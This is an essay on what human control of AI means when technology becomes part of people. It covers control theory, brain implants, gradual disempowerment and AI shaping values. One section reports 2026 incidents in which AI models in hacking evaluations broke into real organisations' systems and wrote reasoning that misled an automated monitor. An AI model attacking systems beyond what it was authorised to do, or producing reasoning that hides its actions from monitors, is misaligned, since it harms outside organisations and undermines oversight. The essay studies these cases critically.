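Control in the wide sense means setting goals and reliably reaching them. Chin and colleagues add that the goals must be plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever people do. Nobody controls a fair lottery either, because nobody can reliably win one. The reliability required depends on the goal. An engineer may want a machine to work 95% of the time, while a painter has no such figure for making a good painting.

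The *entity* that sets the goals may be separate from the *system* it uses to reach them, or part of it. If a woman sets her thermostat to 20°C, she is the entity and the heating is the system. A teacher who wants her class to learn algebra is both the entity and part of the system, because her beliefs and temperament affect how well the pupils learn. In the Apollo programme, the United States government set the goal of putting a man on the moon, and parts of that government belonged to the system of up to 400,000 workers that achieved it.

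An entity can be "any biological, cyber-physical or social actor", or a combination of these. Otto with his notebook could therefore be an entity, and so could a woman with a brain implant. Entities can also contain smaller entities. For example, a delivery company that chooses the routes can be in control of its deliveries even though its drivers decide how to drive those routes.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control:

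1. *Setting and resetting goals.* The entity can adopt new goals and drop those that have failed or no longer serve a purpose. Someone who keeps failing to get a job can apply elsewhere or decide to retire early.
2. *A working control loop.* The system senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, then senses the result and starts again.
3. *Requisite variety.* The system has enough different responses, and enough strength and speed, to deal with what gets in its way.
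4. *Goal alignment.* The goals of the system's parts don't undermine the goals they are supposed to serve. A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter to the company unless he practises during deliveries.

None of these requires the entity to be free of technology, or the technology to be outside it. Someone who can't remember appointments without a notebook can still decide to see a doctor, notice that she missed the appointment, and book another. The notebook helps her control loop work, whether or not it is part of her mind.

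### How many responses does a controller need?

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics. In this context, variety is the number of different possibilities that something can present. In its simplest form, Ashby's law is:

V(O) ≥ V(D) / V(R)

V(D) is the number of possible disturbances, V(R) is the number of responses available to the controller, and V(O) is the number of different outcomes that remain even if the controller always chooses well. The formula assumes that if the controller always gave the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes.

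Suppose the weather can cool a room by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, and a heater has three settings, which add 4, 8 or 12 degrees. Then V(D) is 12 and V(R) is 3, so there must be at least four different outcomes. With the best choice of setting, the room ends up at the right temperature or one, two or three degrees too warm. To get it right every time, the heater would need 12 settings.

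Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its *intrinsic* variety) from what it will actually do (its *effective* variety). Ashby's law concerns effective variety. If someone configures the heater never to use its highest setting, it still has three settings but will use only two, so the minimum number of outcomes rises from four to six.

The law gives people a reason to combine with technology. Someone with an archive and a calculator as well as their memory can respond to a question in more ways than someone with memory alone. If we took away every tool that helped to form a person's abilities, that person would usually be a worse controller, able to deal with fewer of the things that go wrong.

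But more variety can make alignment harder. A delivery company that gives its drivers more independence can cope with more closed roads, but the drivers also have more opportunities to do something the company doesn't want. Similarly, an AI assistant that can plan a whole journey can also plan one its user doesn't want. She can restrict it to a few approved actions, but then it may be unable to help when her train is cancelled.

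### Control through reasons and understanding

Chin and colleagues don't require people to control AI systems directly, as long as people can reach the goals they care about. Other philosophers ask when a particular machine is under human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments wanted humans to keep such control over the use of force, but policymakers had no detailed theory of it.

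In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account of control on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who can't make himself go outside to help someone isn't sufficiently responsive to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

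Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Clark and Chalmers and apply the theory to larger systems, treating an autonomous machine as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. Their explanation of human control thus starts from the idea that technology can be part of a person, which had seemed to threaten that control.

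Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, and to behave differently if these change. They describe software that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did so by checking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An application that always cites last year's housing subsidy would likewise give correct answers until the subsidy changed.

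The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must understand both. For example, nobody has meaningful control of a weapon if its programmers know its limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

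A person can meet both conditions and still act terribly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may meet them, which is partly why we can blame her.

Neither condition requires a boundary between the human and the machine. We can ask whether an artificial hand moves as its owner intends even if we consider it part of her body, and a patient can understand what an implant in her brain can do. But the conditions seem to require that a person's reasons be partly independent of the technology. Suppose an application gradually persuades an official that short answers are better than complete ones, and then writes short answers. Its drafts now respond perfectly to her reasons, but only because the application changed those reasons.

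Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account partly covers this case. They compare machine behaviour that no human understands and endorses to human behaviour under manipulation or indoctrination. If the official doesn't know how the application is changing her, she may lack the understanding that tracing requires. If she finds out and still prefers short answers, it is harder to say that she has lost control, since people often keep a taste after learning where they got it. But her approval counts only if she could have withheld it, perhaps because she remembered a complaint from a member of parliament who had needed the missing details.

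### Controlling a part of oneself

Chin and colleagues also discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who in 2022 questioned the assumption that control over AI is always good. He thinks such control can resemble self-control, which is usually good and perhaps good in itself, or control over other people, which is often bad and at its extreme is slavery.

If an AI system extends its user's own agency, controlling it may be a form of self-control. Losing control of it would then be a little like getting drunk and losing control of a car. Wanting complete control over a humanoid robot is more worrying. Even if the robot has no mind, it looks and acts like a person, so the desire to control it can symbolise wanting to control a person. But leaving the robot uncontrolled might be unsafe, so Nyholm recommends not giving robots a human form without a strong reason.

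Vacek replied in 2023 that people neither want nor should want complete control. Even a jealous man who wants to choose his partner's clothes doesn't want to decide how often she blinks. An AI system would also save its owner very little work if the owner had to decide every detail. Vacek thinks limited but considerable control is enough, and that such control over other people is often proper. For example, the leader of a research project may check that her team is doing its work, but she may not interfere with their religious beliefs.

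This makes Nyholm's dilemma less severe but doesn't remove it. Researchers normally agree to join a project and can resign from it, whereas a robot built to obey hasn't agreed to its role and can't resign. If the robot were a person, comparing it to an employee would therefore leave out much of what makes an employer's control acceptable.

For hybridity, the case of self-control is more important. If an AI system is part of someone's self, she has more reason to want control over it, and she doesn't have to be separate from it to control it. People often control themselves indirectly. A man who knows that running improves his mood may go for a run when he feels angry. A woman who tells her AI assistant not to suggest purchases after ten in the evening does something similar.

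Clark, quoted in Duus, Cooray and Page (2018), *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency*, urges people to "choose our bio-technological unions very carefully", because in doing so they choose who they are. Duus and colleagues studied eight women in the United Kingdom who used activity trackers or had recently used them. They describe agency as a pendulum that swings between the wearer and the device. For example, the tracker starts monitoring sleep by itself, while the wearer enters what she has eaten. On Clark's advice, she should also think about whether to wear the tracker at all.

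If the assistant is part of the user, the company that runs it has control over a person, which Nyholm finds troubling. So the claim that AI is part of the self strengthens the user's case for controlling it and weakens the company's.

Nyholm extends the idea of self-control to organisations. A military unit that keeps its AI weapons under control could be exercising collective self-control. But people the weapons could harm would hardly regard this as only the unit's business. Even if controlling an AI system is self-control for those who use it, others may need a say in how they control it.

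### When the technology is in the brain

A brain implant makes a person a hybrid physically, not just on a philosophical reading of her habits. The device is inside her and may work directly with signals from her brain. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen patients in the first human trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software learned each patient's patterns. A hand-held device warned of a likely seizure so that the patient could take medication or go somewhere safe. Five interviews were in person and averaged about an hour, and one was by email.

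| Patient | Sense of control | The device and the self |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Felt more in control | Didn't think it had changed him as a person |
| 2 | Had more confidence to do unusual things | Called its effects a natural result of the algorithm's development |
| 3 | Felt she had no control | Felt different from everyone all the time |
| 4 | Ignored the device | Didn't consider it an integral part of the self |
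| 5 | Had more confidence in some respects | Reported nothing about this |
| 6 | Felt able to do everything she wanted | Said that it "became me" |

Gilbert and colleagues report that four patients felt more in control. Only one, Patient 6, described the device as having become part of her. Patient 1 gained a sense of control without any such merger. Six interviews can't show how common either experience is, but Patient 6's case is enough to show that feeling merged with a device doesn't rule out feeling in control.

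Patient 3, by contrast, said the device was "always beeping and always red", and she became depressed. In Ashby's terms, a warning that never changes has no variety, so she couldn't use it to decide when to be careful. She also hadn't thought of herself as epileptic before, and the warnings reminded her constantly that she was. The trouble seems to have come more from what the device signalled and what that meant to her than from having it inside her body.

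All this evidence is about how patients felt, and Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish whether those feelings were accurate. Patient 6 said that with the device nothing could stop her, which the researchers treat as a possible sign that she had a distorted view of her abilities. To find out whether she was in control in Chin and colleagues' sense, someone would have to compare what she set out to do with what she managed to do.

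Newer work also finds a mixture of confidence and dependence. Gilbert (2025), in *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy*, reports on a single quadriplegic patient in a clinical trial. A brain-computer interface is a device that turns brain activity into commands or information for a computer. Gilbert describes a state of "being-of-the-loop", in which the user experiences the device as part of the self and the two together can do things that neither could do alone. This state can bring a heightened sense of control, but also overreliance and severe distress if someone abruptly disconnects the device.

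*AI-driven neural implants for vision and hearing* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups and interviews with 11 people. Five were blind or partially sighted and might use an AI-driven implant in the visual cortex. Three had cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, and might receive new AI software for them. The other three had received an older retinal implant without AI. Participants expected the new devices to make users more autonomous, but there was also concern that predictive functions would reduce users' control. Nobody in the study had used the AI-driven devices, so it is better evidence of what people want from an implant than of how the devices will affect them.

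The research literature is still limited. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review of research on brain-stimulating implants and related treatments, covers 77 works, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries and similar texts and only ten were interview studies. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* adds that patients and researchers may mean different things by autonomy, with one group thinking of independence and the other of self-determination. A man who can now go out alone has gained independence, but he may have less self-determination if he goes only when his implant recommends it.

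Dependence becomes most visible when the device is removed. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* found studies that described powerlessness and loss of control after implantation, as well as greater abilities and a sense of liberty. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) discuss a woman known as Patient R, who had to give up an implant that predicted her seizures. She said she had lost an irreplaceable part of herself.

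Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine users of brain-computer interfaces for *What is it like to use a BCI?* Zhao and Lin, who draw on interviews with users, describe how someone may stop saying that she moves the robotic arm and start saying that she moves her arm. They argue that a patient may validly agree before the operation to have the device removed later, but that this agreement shouldn't settle the matter once she depends on the device and experiences it as part of herself. They recommend asking patients for consent again at intervals and allowing them to leave a study without agreeing to surgery. The issue became more urgent in March 2026, when China approved an implant that helps people with paralysis control hand movements.

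Companies can also take away an implant without surgery. The maker of the Argus II retinal implant discontinued it in 2019 for financial reasons. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues interviewed three recipients of retinal implants, and only one still used the device. On Chin and colleagues' account, an entity can control one goal but not another. This distinction matters for implants because a patient may reliably control what she does today but not whether she can still do it next year.

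### The official and her application

The official in Tokyo has no implant, and her ministry can take the application away. But she relies on it for her work, so we can ask whether she and the application meet the four requirements when she prepares answers for parliament.

*Alignment* holds as long as useful drafts also save time. Japan's Digital Agency wants to reduce officials' workloads, while members of parliament want accurate answers. These goals conflict late in the evening, when the quickest way for an official to reduce her workload is to approve whatever draft is on the screen. The supplier's wish to sell the application to other governments needn't concern the official unless it affects the drafts.

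The application greatly increases her *variety*. Suppose she takes 30 minutes to write or rewrite an answer, so alone she could write eight in a four-hour evening. With the application, she receives 40 drafts. Checking them at three minutes each leaves her two hours, enough to rewrite four. She is allowed to rewrite all 40, but if six need rewriting, two will go out with their faults or arrive late. She and the application together can do far more than she could alone, as long as no more than four drafts need rewriting.

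Her *control loop* is weak at the sensing stage, because the application also chose the earlier answers she checks its drafts against. She could fix this without abandoning the application by searching the archive herself for a few answers each evening, or by asking a colleague who knows the subject. Chin and colleagues, citing a theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant, say that a good decision-maker needs a good model of what it is trying to influence. Part of the official's model can be in files and software, as long as she has some way to discover when it is wrong.

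*Setting and resetting goals* is the hardest requirement to judge. Tonight she can decide that parliament deserves a franker answer than the application has drafted, and write one. Over several years, the drafts may change what she considers frank. Chin and colleagues accept that people's goals depend on beliefs and values they didn't always choose, so this influence alone wouldn't mean she had lost control. She would lose it only if she couldn't revise a goal when she had reason to. One sign would be that she stopped aiming for answers the application hadn't suggested, even when the facts called for them.

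The result also depends on whom we count as the entity. If it is the official and the application together, a goal that the application supplied is one of the entity's own goals, and the entity may be fully in control while the official contributes almost nothing. If it is the official alone, she has lost much of her control in the same situation. Chin and colleagues' definition allows both descriptions, so they insist on asking who is in control, and at what level. Parliament has a practical reason to ask about the official herself, since she has to explain the answer if it turns out to be wrong.

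## What would be lost if humans lost control of AI?

Active loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against human direction or finds a way around it. This would happen on a small scale if the application sent out a draft that the official in Tokyo had rejected. Passive loss occurs when people hand over decisions until they can no longer intervene. This could happen to her ministry if it stopped training people to write answers without the application, even if the application did everything it was asked to do.

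### Conflict and handover

Active loss of control requires a conflict between what someone directs a system to do and what it does, but the system can be part of that person. If a brain implant keeps stimulating after its owner has switched it off, she has lost control of it, whether or not we count the implant as part of her. Epileptic seizures happen in a person's own brain, yet she has little control over them. So an AI system that was part of its user could still escape her control. To describe this loss, we only need to know what she told the system to do and whether it did it.

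*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* uses the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between four ways a system can behave: it can follow orders literally, interpret them with common sense, work out what the person wants, or act on what it expects people to approve without waiting for an order. Someone who tells her assistant to clear her calendar for Friday probably doesn't want it to delete the note about her mother's birthday. A system that interprets more makes fewer such mistakes, but its user is less able to predict what it will do. Yampolskiy thinks that people who delegate decisions completely have lost control, even if no system ever resisted them.

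People who hand decisions to an AI system still have control if they can take those decisions back. Suppose a city council lets an AI system decide who gets public housing, and over ten years its housing office shrinks from thirty people to two. The council then votes to put families with disabled children first. If the supplier can make that change within a week, the council depends heavily on the system but still controls the result. If nobody can find out how the system ranks applicants, and two people can't do the work by hand, the council can't put its decision into effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part, and that this pressure to serve people will weaken as AI replaces them.

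A hybridity theorist could object that humans have been irreversibly delegating tasks to technology for thousands of years. No modern city could run without writing, and few people would call that a loss of control. But a council that depends on writing can still decide either way, whereas it can neither do without the housing system nor change the system's rankings. We can establish both facts about the housing system without settling where anyone's mind ends, although we need to distinguish the council's vote from the system's ranking.

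### Has the takeover already happened?

In *Technology Panel Intervention*, Verbeek repeats his objection to setting humans against technologies, but he is discussing smart environments, biotechnologies and robots, not an AI takeover. Others have inferred that the fear of a takeover depends on this opposition between humans and technologies.

The philosopher Francesca Ferrando argues along these lines in *Who is Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025, first published in 2022). In popular Western stories about AI, according to Ferrando, humans are "us", machines are "them", and "we" are about to lose our rule over the planet. Like Haraway, Ferrando connects this division with other pairs, such as man and woman, that have helped some people dominate others. Ferrando also objects that the stories don't specify which humans rule. People whom racism or sexism kept out of political life never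 had that power to lose.

Ferrando adds that AI has in a sense already taken over. Most people couldn't survive today without electricity, infrastructure and complex machines, and commercial food supply chains rely heavily on AI. The effects of the 2021 cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, showed how vulnerable this dependence makes people. Ferrando wants readers to become aware of their situation, not resign themselves to it, and accepts that a regulator to oversee superintelligent AI, which Elon Musk has called for, is clearly necessary at present. But the essay objects to Musk's idea that people must connect their brains to computers to keep up with AI, which was part of his reason for founding the company Neuralink. Ferrando thinks that people who accept this idea out of fear turn themselves into machines to defeat machines.

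These claims are mostly about concepts, and Ferrando doesn't estimate how likely an AI system is to escape human control. The charge of dualism is fair against stories about humans losing their supremacy. But the idea of active loss of control requires only a rough distinction between a system and the people directing it, and wanting to be able to stop a machine, such as a train, doesn't imply that humans should rule everything else.

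People already depend on technology, but the takeover they fear is one in which they can no longer direct it. A hospital depends completely on electricity, yet its staff still decide which patients to treat. People could depend on AI to the same extent and still direct it. The pipeline attack suggests that dependence makes losing control more dangerous, since the attackers could do so much harm only because so many people needed the fuel.

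People who have no control over AI can also lose something if others lose control of it. A warehouse packer, for example, has no control over the system that sets her pace, but she can complain to a manager, join a union or sue the company. If the managers also lost control of the system, they could no longer grant what she asked for, even if she won.

Ferrando makes one causal claim, that stories about AI as an enemy help to create that enemy. Neuralink is some evidence that fear of AI influences what people build, but in that case they built a brain implant, so it doesn't show that fear makes AI systems more likely to resist their operators.

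### What 81 papers assume

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine how academic authors make out-of-control AI seem plausible. In September 2024, they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). They found 233 publications and were left with 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and anything that didn't focus on the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and which economic, material and political conditions it discussed.

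Many papers define AI by comparing it with humans, often as rivals in a contest such as chess. Many connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or a similar mental state, and tend to assume that AI will acquire one. Probability estimates are common and vary widely. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another speculates that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and political decisions that AI development depends on.

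One exception is a paper by Leggett, which compares out-of-control AI to the capitalist economy. In Leggett's view, people have already built a "corporate market machine" that manipulates individuals better than any human could, and given it the single goal of a return on capital. This resembles passive loss of control, because it doesn't require a machine that rebels. It also resembles Haraway's account of domination, except that Haraway emphasised that particular companies and armies did the dominating.

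Bareis and colleagues are right that consciousness is a poor starting point, but neither the official definitions of loss of control nor the examples of the implant and the housing system mention it. Their criticism therefore applies to a group of papers, not to the concept. The same is true of their complaint that authors present AI as an independent agent, isolated from the real world. A model needs chips and electricity, so whoever runs the data centre can in principle turn it off, but they may be reluctant to if they earn most of their income from it. Considering infrastructure can therefore make a loss of control look more or less likely, depending on the case.

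Bareis and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are better described as speculative "wishful worries" than as plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence only partly supports this. They acknowledge that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and they give no probability for them. Showing that authors have argued badly for these scenarios does not show that the scenarios are implausible. The study's sample also excludes books, blogs and commentaries, where Bareis and colleagues say much of this debate takes place.

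*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* evaluates 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability of a system to copy itself. Overall it finds loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The evidence for deception is the broadest, while the two studies of self-copying have conflicting results. None of the studies scores highly on whether its results would carry over from artificial settings to real use, and they cover only systems available up to mid-2025.

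### An exercise that reached the real world

Evidence from outside artificial settings emerged in 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tests their hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such tests. In September, it published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

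The people who set up the tests intended an attack on an invented target inside a closed exercise, but the result was an intrusion into systems whose owners had not agreed to it. We can describe this difference without a theory of the self, as long as we know which computers belonged to the exercise and what the people in charge had authorised. Even if every engineer involved had worked with Claude for years and sincerely regarded it as part of her own mind, the other organisations' computers would still have been outside the exercise.

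The most promising reply is that the intention itself was vague, because none of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it could reach the company from there and the company had the fictional target's name. The vague instructions make it harder to say what the model should have inferred, but what people wanted is still clear, since nobody had wanted an attack on a real company. When researchers reran parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often.

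Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related incident outside the September assessment. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic, too, was most concerned about Mythos 5. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real. In reruns, it stopped only when researchers made the evidence unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. Anthropic judged that its models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide anything and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic was assessing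 its own products, but it has also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

These incidents were therefore active, but they fell well short of a takeover. Stix and colleagues distinguish *deviation*, which does little harm and is easy to end, from *bounded* loss of control, which is severe but easy to end, and *strict* loss of control, which is severe and hard to end. The incidents were at most bounded, because nothing suggests that the models would have resisted being switched off. But people have to notice an incident before they can end it, and Anthropic did not find one of these, which took place in January, until August.

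Hybridity matters more for how people discovered and interpreted the incident. In July, the company said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this on the models' written reasoning, and in September it said that this basis did not justify such strong claims. The company's automatic monitor, built on another Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but about 50% when researchers hid Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions. The written reasoning had misled both the people and the monitor, much as the official in Tokyo might come to share her drafting agent's blind spots.

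People's preferences had also helped to shape the model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises meant to teach it limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The second version's training left out these exercises and discouraged unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

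Verbeek could use this as an example of humans and technologies shaping each other, since a wish for a tool that got on with the job influenced what the tool became. Ferrando could point out that human choices lay behind the danger, although nobody chose or ordered the intrusions. Despite this shared history, Anthropic can still identify which choice it regrets and train later models differently. The other organisations still lost control, for some hours, over who was in their own systems.

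### The rewritten notebook

The idea of losing control is harder to apply when a technology is so close to a person that nobody separate from it seems to exist who could lose anything. Suppose a gallery owner secretly opens Otto's notebook, crosses out 53rd Street and writes in the address of his own gallery. Otto looks up the museum, trusts what he reads and walks to the gallery.

Under Clark and Chalmers's original conditions, the new address in Otto's notebook isn't one of his beliefs, because he never consciously accepted it. Someone has removed a belief and put a forged entry in its place. If we drop the requirement of past acceptance, as Clark does, Otto now believes that the museum is at the new address, and someone else has given him that belief without his knowledge. People who think the mind is confined to the head would say that someone has tampered with his equipment. On all three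 views, Otto wanted to go to the museum, and another person decided where he went instead.

So people can lose control of something even when it is part of them. Work on *hostile scaffolding* helps to answer whether that makes the loss worse. Scaffolding here means anything outside a person that changes how hard a mental task is, such as a calendar or a slide rule. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett call it hostile if it undermines the interests of the person doing the task and serves those of someone else who has influenced how it works or where it is. If a confusing calendar makes its owner lose a contract, it isn't hostile just because her competitor gains, but it would be if the competitor had recommended it hoping to confuse her.

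Their main example is the slot machine. On old mechanical machines, players could get a fair idea of the odds by watching the reels. Later machines used software to pick the result and then animated the reels to match. Suppose each of three reels shows ten positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. The chance of three jackpot symbols looks like 1 in 10 × 10 × 10, or 1 in 1,000. But if the software chooses from 50 numbers for each reel, and only one stands for the jackpot symbol, the real chance is 1 in 50 × 50 × 50, or 1 in 125,000. The reels still appear to help the player decide whether to continue, but they now encourage her to play longer than she would if she knew the odds.

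Casinos can also adapt to individual players. Timms and Spurrett describe a system, planned in 2005, that used a player's past behaviour to predict how much she could lose before she stopped playing. Shortly before that point, a "Luck Ambassador" would bring her vouchers. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos switched to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits directly to the machine.

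Timms and Spurrett set aside the question of where minds end, so they don't argue that hostile scaffolding is worse when it is part of someone's mind. But their account suggests why it might be. Someone can exploit Otto through his notebook because he relies on it, and the ways he relies on it are also what make it a candidate for being part of his mind. If he suspected that an entry was forged, he would have little to check it against. A gambler who learns how the reels work can avoid slot machines, but Otto would lose the true entries along with the false one if he threw away his notebook.

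None of this requires the notebook to be part of Otto's mind. Reliance and trust come in degrees, and Sterelny regards extended minds as extreme cases of the support people generally get from their surroundings. On that view, the danger grows with Otto's dependence and does not suddenly increase when we start to call the notebook part of him. The extended mind thesis would change the kind of wrong he suffers, because the forger would have interfered with his mind as well as deceived him. That is a more serious accusation, as the case of the torn-out page suggested.

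People can also lose control of a technology while it still serves their interests. Imagine that the museum has moved, and Otto's sister secretly corrects the address in his notebook. This isn't hostile, because Otto gets where he wants to go. But his sister has shown that she can send him anywhere, and he now depends on her goodwill. If she later redirects him for her own benefit, the notebook becomes hostile, although her power over him hasn't increased. Otto had already lost control when she corrected the address, and people who ask only whether an AI system serves its users' interests would miss this kind of loss.

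Researchers who study harmful scaffolding accept that people think with the help of things around them. In the *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025) say that they and all the contributors believe artefacts and social practices make important positive contributions to mental life. These researchers see human dependence on technology as a reason to look for the harm it can do.

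How common such harm will be is less certain. According to Timms and Spurrett, Sterelny accepts that someone might alter Otto's notebook, but thinks the danger is mostly limited to high-stakes dealings between individuals. He considers shared resources safer, because someone who put false underground maps in every station would go to great expense without knowing whom they would mislead or how they would profit. Timms and Spurrett answer that a casino doesn't need to target a particular victim, because it gains from anyone who walks in. They add that phones now let companies follow and influence individual users cheaply.

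An AI assistant with a memory lacks both protections that Sterelny describes. Its records about a user are as private as Otto's notebook, so no other user will notice a mistake in them. But the company that runs it can alter millions of these records at once, differently for each person. If the company did so deliberately, the user would have lost control to the company, which would still control the assistant. If the assistant altered the records against the company's instructions, both the user and the company would have lost control of it.

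She could protect herself by keeping a copy elsewhere and occasionally comparing the two, just as Otto could leave a second notebook with a friend.

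## Can human values be preserved if technology helps to form them?

If Otto's notebook and his friend's copy give different addresses for the museum, he can walk to 53rd Street and look. Comparing someone's values with an earlier record settles much less. Suppose the official in Tokyo thought five years ago that housing subsidies should cover half of a poor family's rent, and now thinks a third is enough. The record shows that she changed her mind, but not whether she was right to. She may have learned something about public finances, or a few thousand slightly stingy drafts may have gradually accustomed her to less generous subsidies.

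If the application helps to form her values, it changes both its drafts and the standard she judges them by. The drafts could then please her more and more without getting any better. This makes her values harder to protect than control in the narrow sense, which she can keep no matter where her opinions came from.

Parents, schools and newspapers also shape people's values, so people have never had values free of outside influence to use as a standard. They need a way to tell the influences they should accept from those they shouldn't.

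### Privacy and Google Glass

Verbeek's ultrasound case suggested that a device can give parents desires they couldn't have had without it. In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and Verbeek use Google Glass to look for a similar effect on privacy as a value. Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera. Google began selling it to a limited group of early users in 2013. People nearby couldn't easily tell whether the wearer was filming them.

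Kudina and Verbeek studied how people articulated new meanings of privacy in online discussions about the device. They call this "morality in the making". For instance, someone who had thought of privacy mainly as keeping letters and medical records secret might imagine a stranger in a café looking at her through such glasses, and find that she also wants not to be recorded in public.

The study addresses the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what it does, it has become hard to change. The problem is worse if technologies also change values, because people may then judge a technology's effects by values it helped to form. Kudina and Verbeek propose watching values while they are changing, which they think allows a modest kind of anticipation. Observers can notice what people are starting to object to now without predicting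 the morality of 2050.

Online comments are limited evidence because commenters are self-selected, and a comment records what someone thinks on one day, not how her view has changed. Another possible explanation is that the value stayed the same and the device only gave it a new application. The woman in the café may always have wanted strangers to leave her alone, but until then nobody could film her so discreetly. If so, her old value could still serve as a standard for judging the glasses.

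I doubt we can always choose between these explanations, because people's values are rarely precise enough to cover cases they have never imagined. But under either one, a 1990 survey of what people meant by privacy would have been a poor guide to what they would want from Google Glass.

### What working with AI does to people's judgments

Experiments can test influence more directly because researchers can vary the AI and measure the effect on people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of such experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

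In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. New participants then did the task with this network. Working alone, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, the average rose to 56.3%, and in the last block of trials it reached 61.4%. The rise was 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large.

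Participants gave each answer before they saw the network's, so they were applying a tendency they had picked up from it in earlier trials to new faces, not just copying it. Participants whose partners were other people showed no significant change. The AI label also had an effect. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, participants' share of "more sad" answers rose from 49% to 54.6%.

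The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. A model can predict inconsistent answers better by giving the more common answer more often than people did. In an extreme test, the researchers trained the network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then classified every group of faces as sad. If language models learn moral opinions the same way, they will exaggerate people's leanings most on the questions where people are least sure. But the network was a small image classifier, so this is only a conjecture.

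Another experiment had 120 participants estimate what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that guessed about 25 percentage points too high raised their average error in that direction from 0.6 to 2.7 points, a small effect of 0.28 standard deviations. An accurate algorithm reduced the size of their errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally. A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, which produced pictures of White men 85% of the time when asked for financial managers. After seeing its pictures, participants were more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager.

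Glickman and Sharot could identify bias in the first two experiments because they knew how sad the faces were and where the dots were going. Experiments on political opinions have no correct answer to compare against. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the experiment that started this line of research. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

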